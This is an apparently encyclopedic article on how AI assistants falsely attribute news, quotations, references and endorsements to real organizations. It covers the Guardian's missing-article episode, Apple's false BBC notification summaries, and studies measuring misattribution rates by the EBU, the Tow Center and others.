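# Language models falsely attributing claims and content to real organizations

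## What does it mean for a model to attribute something falsely to an organization?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, including the answers given by AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. These answers often name a source, such as a newspaper that reported something, a company that announced it or a medical institute that advises it. Sometimes the organization is real but the report, announcement or advice does not exist. A false attribution is an output that presents a real organization as the source, author or endorser of something it did not publish, say or endorse. The organization usually has no part in the exchange and may never learn of it.

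False attribution partly overlaps with hallucination, the field's term for content that a model makes up and presents as fact. But an assistant can also credit a true fact to a newspaper that never printed it, in which case only the attribution is made up.

### How a source's name gets into an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the company developing the model runs it over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training then makes the model answer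 questions rather than just continue text.

Next-token prediction does not involve looking anything up in an archive. Suppose the text so far ends with "according to a 2019 article in the Guardian by". In the training text, the names of Guardian journalists tend to follow common phrases like this, so those names get high probabilities. After the name, a headline in the Guardian's style becomes likely. If the training text mentioned a particular article often enough, the output may match it. Otherwise, the same procedure may produce something that only resembles an article. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that hallucinations will persist as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism, though gaps in the training data and weak filtering of outputs also contribute.

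Many assistants can search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents, typically web pages, and gives the model their text along with the user's question. The model still writes token by token, but the text it continues now includes the documents' own words, so it is much more likely to report them accurately. An assistant that has searched can also copy the address of a page it fetched, whereas one relying on training alone generates a web address as it does any other string of likely characters.

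A model that searches the web can still get things wrong, because it may fetch an unreliable page or depart from what a reliable page says. Shao's example of an unreliable page is an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, which Google's AI Overview cited as fact in February 2025. The richest collection of departures from reliable pages is the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, compiled from more than 3,000 answers that journalists evaluated in mid-2025. In one answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died and the source it cited correctly named the new Pope.

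### Six errors in one sentence

A fictional local newspaper, the *Harwick Courier*, printed a single article about the town's swimming pool on 3 March. The article reported that the council would keep the pool open until at least September, and quoted a Councillor Dunn as saying, "We may have to close it in the autumn." An accurate assistant could write, "The *Harwick Courier* reported on 3 March that the pool will stay open until at least September." The examples below show six ways that sentence could go wrong.

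| Kind of error | What the assistant writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly fabricated content | "The *Harwick Courier* reported on 3 March that inspectors had found asbestos in the pool." | The *Courier* printed nothing of the kind. |
| Altered quotation | "Councillor Dunn told the *Harwick Courier* on 3 March: 'We will close it in the autumn.'" | Dunn said "may have to". |
| Distorted summary | "The *Harwick Courier* reported on 3 March that the pool will close in September." | The article is real, but September was the earliest date and closure was only a possibility. |
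| True content, wrong source | "The *Harwick Courier* reported on 3 March that the pool loses £4,000 a week." | The figure is right, but a rival paper found and published it. |
| Non-existent reference or link | "The pool will stay open until at least September (*Harwick Courier*, 'Lido Wins Summer Reprieve')." | The fact is right, but no article has that headline and the link leads nowhere. |
| Invented endorsement or partnership | "The *Harwick Courier*, our news partner, recommends the Lakeside Club as an alternative to the pool." | The *Courier* has no such partnership and recommended nothing. |

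The test in every row is whether the *Courier* published, said or endorsed what the model attributed to it, regardless of whether it is true. In a real case from 2025, Copilot was asked about NATO and answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, citing a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The answer was wrong, since Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO had 32 members. But the *Toolkit* records that Copilot cited the story accurately, so the answer was out of date but did not falsely attribute anything to CBC.

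Real outputs don't always fit neatly into the table. ChatGPT told a BBC evaluator that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had brought in bird-flu zones where poultry had to stay indoors, attaching this fabricated content to a genuine link to a BBC article that didn't say it. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian news site 1tv.ge about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and treated the lack of coverage as a denial by the site, concluding that "according to 1tv.ge" Musk had not made one.

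Even a very small change to a quotation makes the attribution false, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. Nieman Lab reported on a BBC study from early 2025 in which 13% of the quotes that assistants sourced to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. Professionals can miss such errors too. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Poilievre is an individual, but an organization can be misquoted in the same way, when a paraphrase that changes "may have to" to "will" is presented as a quotation.

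Distorted summaries are harder to define, since every summary leaves something out. A reasonable test is whether someone who read the original would say it reported something else. Gemini failed this test when it described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as falling on goods "including fentanyl-related items". The White House document it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking, and imposed none on such items. The organization in this case was a government office, and none of the six kinds of false attribution is specific to newspapers.

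Models often credit the wrong organization for ordinary reasons. Newspapers reprint stories from news agencies and from each other, so the same text appears under several names, and the *Toolkit* has a separate category for incorrect attribution of such syndicated content. A model can also invent both a source and the fact it supposedly supports. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor any official EU policy of that name existed. Invented partnerships are more plausible because real ones exist. Apple, for example, now has commercial agreements with many publishers, and few readers could say which ones.

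The six also differ in how easily a reader can catch them. A reader can discover a dead link by clicking it. An altered quotation is harder to catch because the link leads to a real article on the right subject by the right person, and the reader can find the change only by comparing the quotation with the article word by word. To catch a fabricated report with no link, the reader has to establish that it was never published, which is difficult even for the publisher.

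### Three neighbouring problems

False attribution presents an organization as the source of something it didn't say, and the content can be about any subject. This differs from a false statement about the organization. "The *Harwick Courier* went bankrupt in 2024" may be false and damaging, but it doesn't use the newspaper's authority to support a claim.

Copying without credit is nearly the reverse of false attribution. If an assistant reproduces the *Courier*'s article word for word and leaves out the name, it takes the newspaper's work without harming its reputation. The same product can do both, and fourteen news publishers made both complaints against the AI company Cohere. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes copyright claims alongside trademark claims over invented articles bearing the publishers' names. A federal judge in New York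 declined to dismiss either set of claims.

False attribution differs from deliberate impersonation, in which someone asks a model for a fake *Courier* front page and posts it online as real. The page misuses the *Courier*'s name, but the user is the one deceiving people, with the model as a tool. Shao places such fakes and hallucinations at opposite ends of a range of human control, since a person who fakes a newspaper means to deceive, whereas a hallucination arises from the system without any such intention. In practice, a user who impersonates a newspaper knows the truth and misleads other people, while false attribution misleads the user first.

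### The Guardian's missing articles

The first widely reported case came to light in early April 2023. A researcher had asked a Guardian journalist about an article the journalist had supposedly written a few years before. The journalist had covered the subject but could not remember writing the article, and staff found no trace of it. The researcher had got the reference from ChatGPT, which then usually answered from its training alone. In the week that Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, made the story public, a student asked the paper's archive team about another missing article by a named journalist. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* reported that the paper's systems had no record of that article either.

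InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"* reported that the chatbot had produced citations to articles that did not exist, which the table calls a non-existent reference. Some coverage was less exact and gave the impression that ChatGPT had written whole counterfeit articles. Futurism, for example, wrote of "entire articles and bylines". Moran wrote that the invented piece seemed believable even to the journalist who supposedly wrote it. In a later interview with Tobitt, in *Generative AI and The Guardian*, Moran explained that the references paired plausible headlines with real journalists on the correct beats, and that the paper had checked even its lists of deleted stories before it could be sure.

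A failed search is weak evidence that an article never existed, because newspapers do sometimes remove articles. Moran worried that references to nonexistent articles would feed conspiracy theories about the quiet removal of stories on sensitive subjects. The Guardian set up a working group and a small engineering team to study the technology, and in June 2023 it published principles for its own use of generative AI, including a requirement that an editor sign off on any such use. These measures were sensible, but they governed only the Guardian's use of AI and did not affect what ChatGPT attributed to the newspaper.

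### A false headline under the BBC's name

Apple's case involved a different technique and a different error. In late 2024 the company introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features including short summaries of the notifications on a user's iPhone. Willison (2024) understood the summaries to come from a small language model running on the phone. The model did not need to search for or recall anything, since the headlines were in its input.

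In mid-December 2024, within days of its UK launch, Apple Intelligence's notification summary feature condensed several BBC alerts into one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the US insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC reported that the rest of the notification, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate. On 21 November the same feature had apparently reduced a *New York Times* report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", although the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot. Omitting the warrant was enough to make the summary report an arrest that hadn't happened.

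Apple's software showed the false summary as a notification from the BBC's app, beside the BBC's logo, so the model did not have to write the BBC's name for the summary to be attributed to the BBC. Part of the false attribution therefore came from the product's design, and displaying the same summary differently would have led readers to attribute it to a different author. This is one reason to distinguish a model's developer from its deployer, the company that puts the model into a product, even though Apple was both.

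The BBC complained in December, and Apple at first declined to comment. On 3 January 2025 the feature produced two more false BBC alerts, one that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and one that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple then promised an update, saying in a statement carried by the Jersey Evening Post's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* that the features were "in beta" and that new labelling would make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this inadequate, with some reason, because readers can learn from a label that software wrote the words, but not whether the BBC reported the event.

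False alerts under the *Washington Post*'s name followed in mid-January, including one that Pete Hegseth had been fired. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*, starting with a test version of its software. The summaries returned to testers in July 2025 with a warning in red, quoted by AppleInsider: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." The warning was still in place in August 2026, according to Pearl's *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers to supply its Siri AI assistant. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026) lists the BBC and the *Washington Post* among the partners.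 Siri's answers will link to their sources.

### Who has something at stake

Few readers can check a report from Damascus for themselves, so they use the name of the organization reporting it to decide how much to trust it. A false attribution distorts that judgement even when the content is true, because readers give the claim the wrong source's credibility. In Moran's words, a trusted name "adds legitimacy and weight to a persuasively written fantasy".

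The named organization wants control over what appears as its own work. The BBC's complaint was about whether audiences "can trust any information or journalism published in our name". Both pride and money are at stake, since a reputation for accuracy attracts a newspaper's readers, and MediaPost described the Guardian's brand and goodwill as being "hijacked". But the organization's interest can differ from the reader's, since a made-up scoop that flatters the *Courier* misleads readers and may not harm the *Courier*.

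Developers have an interest in being able to name sources, because an answer with sources is more useful and easier to check. The *Toolkit* counts a failure to provide sources as a defect, so a developer who responded to every complaint by removing names would replace one fault with another. The parties disagree about how much error to tolerate in exchange for named sources. When Apple suspended its summaries, Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, demanded that they stay off "until there is zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. In the same article, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that firms had no systematic way to guarantee this short of human oversight. No one could sell a product that needed a person to check every summary on every phone, so a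 zero-risk rule would, on Bright's account, have meant no news summaries.

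## How often do AI assistants misattribute news to real outlets, and how is it measured?

Published error rates for AI assistants that handle news range from 4% to 94%. Some of this spread reflects differences between products, but much of it depends on what the researchers counted.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about the news. Sixty of the answers name at least one source, and together they contain 120 attributions. A checker finds that 12 of the attributions are false, spread across 9 answers.

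| What the checker counts | Sum | Rate | What the rate tells you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false attribution, out of all answers | 9 of 100 | 9% | How often someone who asks about the news will meet one |
| Answers with a false attribution, out of answers that name a source | 9 of 60 | 15% | How often an answer that names a source gets at least one wrong |
| False attributions, out of all attributions | 12 of 120 | 10% | How likely any single "according to" is to be false |

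One of these three rates can change while another stays the same. If the assistant named sources in only 30 answers and made 60 attributions, with 6 false ones spread across 5 answers, its rate per answer would drop from 9% to 5%. Its rate per attribution would still be 10%, because it would be naming fewer sources but no more accurately.

The checker also needs a rule for attributions that no one can verify. "According to the *Harwick Courier*", with no headline, date or link, could refer to anything the paper ever printed. If 6 of the other 108 attributions were like this, the rate per attribution could be between 10% and 15%, depending on how many of the 6 were false.

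### Journalists grade four assistants

The BBC and the EBU ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news and published the results in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the researchers did not choose them to provoke errors. They tested the free products on default settings, which at the time meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini.

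Each question began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Both steps made answers more likely to name a broadcaster. This suited the researchers' aim of seeing how assistants treat broadcasters' work, but the results don't carry over directly to people who ask a question without requesting a particular source.

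271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing and several other criteria, choosing between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", and as minor otherwise.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The table gives each assistant's rates of significant issues. The last column shows the EBU's counts divided by the number of answers that referred to the broadcaster running the test.

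| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue | Quotation error, among answers with quotations | Broadcaster's content inaccurately reproduced, among answers referring to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% | 13% |

Gemini alone produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Without it, the overall sourcing figure would have been 18%.

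### How much of the 31% is false attribution?

The EBU's 31% covers three faults: citing a source that did not support the claim, giving no source, and making a claim about sourcing that was incorrect or impossible to verify. An answer with no source can't be a false attribution, and the EBU did not divide the 31% between the three faults, so the figure can't be read as the rate at which assistants misattribute news.

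Gemini did not link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made an incorrect or unverifiable claim about its source, typically by using a phrase like "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linking to a different organization or to nothing. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. The 42% and 54% overlap because an answer can name a broadcaster without linking to anything.

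When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini answered that "CBC News emphasizes that human-caused climate change created the critical underlying conditions". None of Gemini's five links went to CBC, and the only source CBC's evaluators could find for the statements was interviews with experts. Even if an expert had said this on air, Gemini was wrong to attribute the opinion to CBC. Gemini similarly listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's then leader, Viktor Orbán.

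The 54% is best read as an upper limit on this kind of false attribution by Gemini, because it includes claims that might have been true. The researchers also suspected that their own instructions had encouraged false attributions. NPR, the American public radio network, had told Gemini to use NPR sources where possible. Gemini wrote that it was "drawing from NPR sources" and then listed 11 links, none of them to NPR. If the researchers were right, people who don't mention an outlet in their question will see fewer false attributions.

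Another of the study's questions comes closer to measuring false attribution. When journalists marked an answer as significantly inaccurate, they also recorded whether it cited their own organization but reproduced its content inaccurately, an error the previous section called a distorted summary. This occurred in 288 of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster, or 13%. Including misquotations raises the EBU's figure to 15%.

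Gemini did no worse than the other assistants on this measure, but that may understate its errors, since a journalist can't compare an answer with an article that the answer doesn't identify. The measure also misses articles that never existed. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced believable links to nonexistent pages, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK, like the Guardian, worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories on divisive subjects.

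### Misquotation

Among the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or in who had said them. In 87 of these 128 answers, at least one error occurred where the answer cited the broadcaster that was grading it. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave a list headed "Key Quotes". It quoted the leader of the Unite union as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". The BBC article it cited quoted her as complaining of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", which means nearly the same thing. Perplexity also attributed a statement to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

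The EBU's 12% and the 13% of altered or missing quotations in the BBC's first study have different denominators. The BBC's figure is a share of quotations, while the EBU's is a share of answers with quotations, each of which can contain several. If those answers had two quotations on average, and each faulty answer had one bad quotation, the rate per quotation would be only about 6%. The faulty answers make up just under 5% of all 2,709 answers, including those with no quotations.

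### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from two rounds. In December 2024, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue of some kind, compared with 37% of 237 in the 2025 round. With samples this large, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be. Copilot's sourcing improved most, with significant sourcing issues falling from 27% to 10% of its answers, while Gemini's rate stayed at about 47%.

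The two rounds also differed in ways unrelated to the models' progress. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. But the second round's questions had to be set further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. This would have made the improvement look bigger. It isn't possible to say which effect was larger.

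The results are for products that soon changed. By 16 October 2025, days before the report came out, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in the free version of ChatGPT.

### Earlier tests: where did this quotation come from?

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested attribution more directly and found much higher error rates. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published its first test, *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content*, in November 2024. The researchers took ten quotations from each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT's new search tool to identify the source. They chose passages that Google or Bing returned within the first three results. ChatGPT got 153 of the 200 partly or entirely wrong, and its answers indicated any difficulty only seven times.

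More than a third of the responses contained incorrect citations. For example, ChatGPT credited a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to an article in *Time*. For a *New York Times* piece about an endangered whale, it cited a website that had plagiarized the whole article. Its answers could also vary. When the researchers asked twice about a passage from the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT credited the *New York Times* the first time and the *Post* the second.

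OpenAI called this "an atypical test of our product", and few people do paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. But the researchers knew the right answer in every case, which is rarely true when an assistant writes freely. A bigger problem for measuring the rate of false attribution is that a wrong date or web address was enough to make a response partly incorrect, so the 153 include responses that named the right publisher.

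In February 2025 the Tow Center repeated the exercise with eight search tools and 1,600 queries. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports an overall failure rate of more than 60%, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. These rates include errors other than crediting the wrong outlet. Grok 3, for example, often identified the right article but attached a made-up link, and 154 of its citations led to error pages. A more direct measure of misattribution is available for the Chinese system DeepSeek, which credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

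Results also depended heavily on how willing each assistant was to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, while ChatGPT never declined and misidentified 134 articles. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more excerpts right than the free ones, but they also got more wrong because they were more willing to give a definite answer. A commercial deal did not guarantee that an assistant would recognize a publisher's articles. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT recognized only one of the paper's ten excerpts.

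The researchers ran each excerpt through each tool only once and warned that the same prompts would probably produce different outputs another time. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the tests now mainly show how poorly the first generation of AI search handled attribution.

### Six chatbots and the day's news, February 2026

A year later, chatbots were getting the news itself right far more often. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for 14 days, from 9 to 22 February 2026, on BBC stories published that day. The stories came from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day the model Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions about each service's articles, and all six chatbots answered every question with web search switched on.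 This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% of its answers correct. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The best systems in comparable earlier tests scored roughly 70–80%. These questions were multiple choice, which makes the task easier. On a later day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

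Suzgun and colleagues told the chatbots to cite their sources and counted the links, but did not check whether the linked pages supported the answers, so they could not report a rate of false attribution. They could, however, test whether chatbots that cite more are also right more often.

The six assistants were ranked by how often they cited any source and by accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relationship. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.54). Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, and ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% of answers and ranked fifth.

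This evidence is limited. With only six chatbots, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a real link. It also compared products with each other, so within a single product, answers with citations could still be more reliable than answers without them. As GPT-5 shows, a chatbot's habit of citing sources does not guarantee its accuracy.

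The chatbots also differed in which outlets they credited. Although every question came from a BBC article, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude in none. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its content and has threatened legal action against firms that ignore this, so the researchers suspect that the low figures partly reflect companies complying. Citing other outlets instead is not misattribution, because a chatbot that reads a fact in the *Hindustan Times* and credits that paper has attributed it correctly, even if the BBC had the story first.

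A chatbot's answer can be marked wrong but correctly attributed, or vice versa. BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, whereas English-language maritime sources put the share at 10–12%. A chatbot that gave the higher figure and credited one of those sources would be marked wrong, even though its attribution was correct. Mismatches of this kind, where the chatbot found a source on the right subject with different details, made up 490 of the 1,497 errors the researchers classified. A chatbot could also pick the right answer, link to a page that doesn't contain it, and still get full marks.

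Only 67 of the errors, about 0.5% of all answers, involved attaching a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. However, a chatbot choosing between five options has little opportunity to attribute anything.

A smaller experiment in the study added a false detail to questions about US and Canadian news. One question asked what percentage of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answered 53% would be confirming the user's false attribution. The four chatbots tested scored 88–96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. Most people who half-remember where they read something will ask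 this way. But the experiment used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, all in English, and the false detail was not always a source.

### Audits from late 2026

Several audits from the second half of 2026 tested newer products, mostly for different faults. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and were inconsistent about how openly they attributed claims to sources. Asking daily improves on the Tow Center's single run because it can catch a chatbot that is right one day and wrong the next.

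In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots repeat false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The results are encouraging for chatbots' handling of propaganda, but a chatbot can reject a false story and still misreport what a newspaper wrote about it.

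Two audits before the US midterm elections examined chatbots' use of misleading sources. NewsGuard put election questions to seven chatbots, and 48.2% of their 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NPR found a similar problem in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

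The 48.2% does not belong in a count of misattributions because, as far as anyone has shown, the *Beacon* did publish what ChatGPT took from it. The deception was that the site posed as a local newspaper, and an assistant that attributed everything correctly would still have passed that deception on.

### The choice of questions

In the EBU's results, the share of answers with problems varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A researcher could therefore get a low or high overall rate by choosing questions of one type. The BBC and EBU instead took popular searches and kept those on which the most broadcasters had published something. This method favours heavily covered international stories over local ones, and assistants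 may behave quite differently when they have to answer from one short article in a local paper.

The assistants were much more likely to give no links at all when answering in languages other than English, which is one reason a single rate for all 14 languages doesn't describe any of them very well.

### Who does the grading

Most of the people who grade how assistants handle news are employed by organizations with a stake in the results. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and some are in court with the companies that make them. CBC/Radio-Canada, which had two newsrooms in the EBU study, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported in July that the EBU had cited the study while campaigning for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. NewsGuard sells reliability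 labels for news sources. AI developers have an equally strong interest in finding that their assistants are accurate.

A grader's interest in the result doesn't make the grade wrong, and the EBU took sensible precautions. It hid the assistants' names, gave the journalists worked examples of each grade, and had project teams check the evidence for every significant issue. That check would have caught unfair marks against an assistant, but not errors that a journalist had missed. But the teams belonged to the same broadcasters as the graders, and the report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed when they graded the same answer independently.

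This matters because the results varied widely. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Among answers containing quotations, the share with significant quotation errors ranged from 2% to 25%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, so chance explains some of the variation, and language explains more. Differences in how strictly the broadcasters graded probably explain some too. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that the politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance", and an editor might well agree, but many readers would not notice the difference.

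### Grading by machine

Checking answers by hand is slow. Some of the EBU's journalists needed several hours for a single answer. Researchers are therefore using other language models, which can grade thousands of answers but also make errors.

How well models work as graders depends on the task. Suzgun and colleagues had three models grade written answers against a known correct answer, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. When three models sorted the chatbots' errors into eight types, all three agreed only 54.5% of the time. Checking an attribution falls between these tasks because the grader has a page to compare with but must still judge whether a summary is fair. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake, and the researchers had not yet compared the models' grades with a human's.

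*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a typical automated method. The researchers split each answer into single claims, downloaded the pages that the assistant had cited or found, and had a model judge whether the pages supported each claim. This gets close to a rate per attribution. It also revealed claims supported by a page that the assistant had found but never cited, so whoever did the reporting got no credit.

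Simpler checks can be misleading. A program can easily test whether a link works and whether the page is on the right subject, but most altered quotations and distorted summaries pass both tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports, warns that high scores on these tests can mask factual errors and create a false sense of trust.

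*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that tests of whether cited pages support the claims assume that the pages exist. If 3–13% of the addresses are made up, such tests overestimate reliability. Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations, of which 10 lead nowhere, and 81 of the other 90 pages support the claims. A grader that skips the dead links will report 90% support, when the true figure is 81%.

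### What happens in ordinary use

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the questions themselves rather than sampling what people ask assistants, so the results don't show how often the public encounters false attributions. The BBC and EBU came closest by starting from real searches, but they then added a request for particular sources and stopped blocking the assistants from their websites. In ordinary use, many broadcasters block assistants, people rarely ask for a specific outlet, and they often ask follow-up questions, which these tests left out.

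Not knowing the misattribution rate matters more as more people use chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as cited by Advanced Television, 10% of respondents now do. If ten million people each asked one news question a week, and 1% of the answers falsely attributed something to a real outlet, there would be 100,000 such answers a week. No one outside the AI companies knows whether the actual rate is higher or lower than 1%.

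Measuring how often assistants misattribute news in real use would require a random sample of anonymized conversations about news, and graders who could search the named outlets' archives as well as open the links. Developers have the conversations and outlets have the archives, so they would need to work together to do this properly. The EBU has asked developers to publish regular results for each language and market, which would be a first step, although developers would be evaluating their own products.

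## How often do models invent references, endorsements and statements from other institutions?

References to scientific papers are easier to check than claims about newspapers, because public databases such as PubMed and Crossref list many millions of papers by title, author and journal. Researchers have used these databases to check tens of thousands of references that models produced. An invented reference can falsely attribute an article to a journal, as happened to the Guardian in 2023. Models can also attribute invented rulings to courts or invented recommendations to charities, but these are harder to count.

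### Three checks on a reference

Suppose an assistant says that chlorine fumes give lifeguards asthma, and cites "Okafor and Lind, 'Airway symptoms in pool staff', *Journal of Leisure Medicine*, 2019" (a made-up example). There are three things to check, in this order:

1. Does the work exist? If the journal is real but never published such an article, the reference is a false attribution to the journal.
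2. Are the details right? If the article exists but appeared in a different journal, the assistant has credited the wrong organization. A wrong page number is a nuisance but doesn't misattribute anything.
3. Does the work support the claim? If Okafor and Lind found that lifeguards cough more but do not get asthma more often, the reference is perfect and the attribution is still false.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes a way to screen student dissertations, sorts bad citations into the same three levels. Software can do most of the checking for the first two, but someone has to read the article to check for the third.

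A working link does not show that a reference is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) looked at 33 invented references to which GPT-4o had attached a DOI, the permanent number that publishers give to an article. Of the 33 DOIs, 21 led to real articles on other subjects.

### References without a search

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The researchers searched four indexes for every title the models gave and reviewed each near match by hand.

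Of the 24,518 answers, 55.4% gave a title that matched no indexed paper. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, and the very small Ministral 3B had the highest, at 98.4%. But Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, and it invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

These rates may be higher than a typical researcher would encounter. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabricated one that Topaz and colleagues had previously found in published work. Some of those sentences may have no real paper to support them, in which case the only good answer is to decline to give a reference. The titles the models produced bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, so the models were not simply repeating them.

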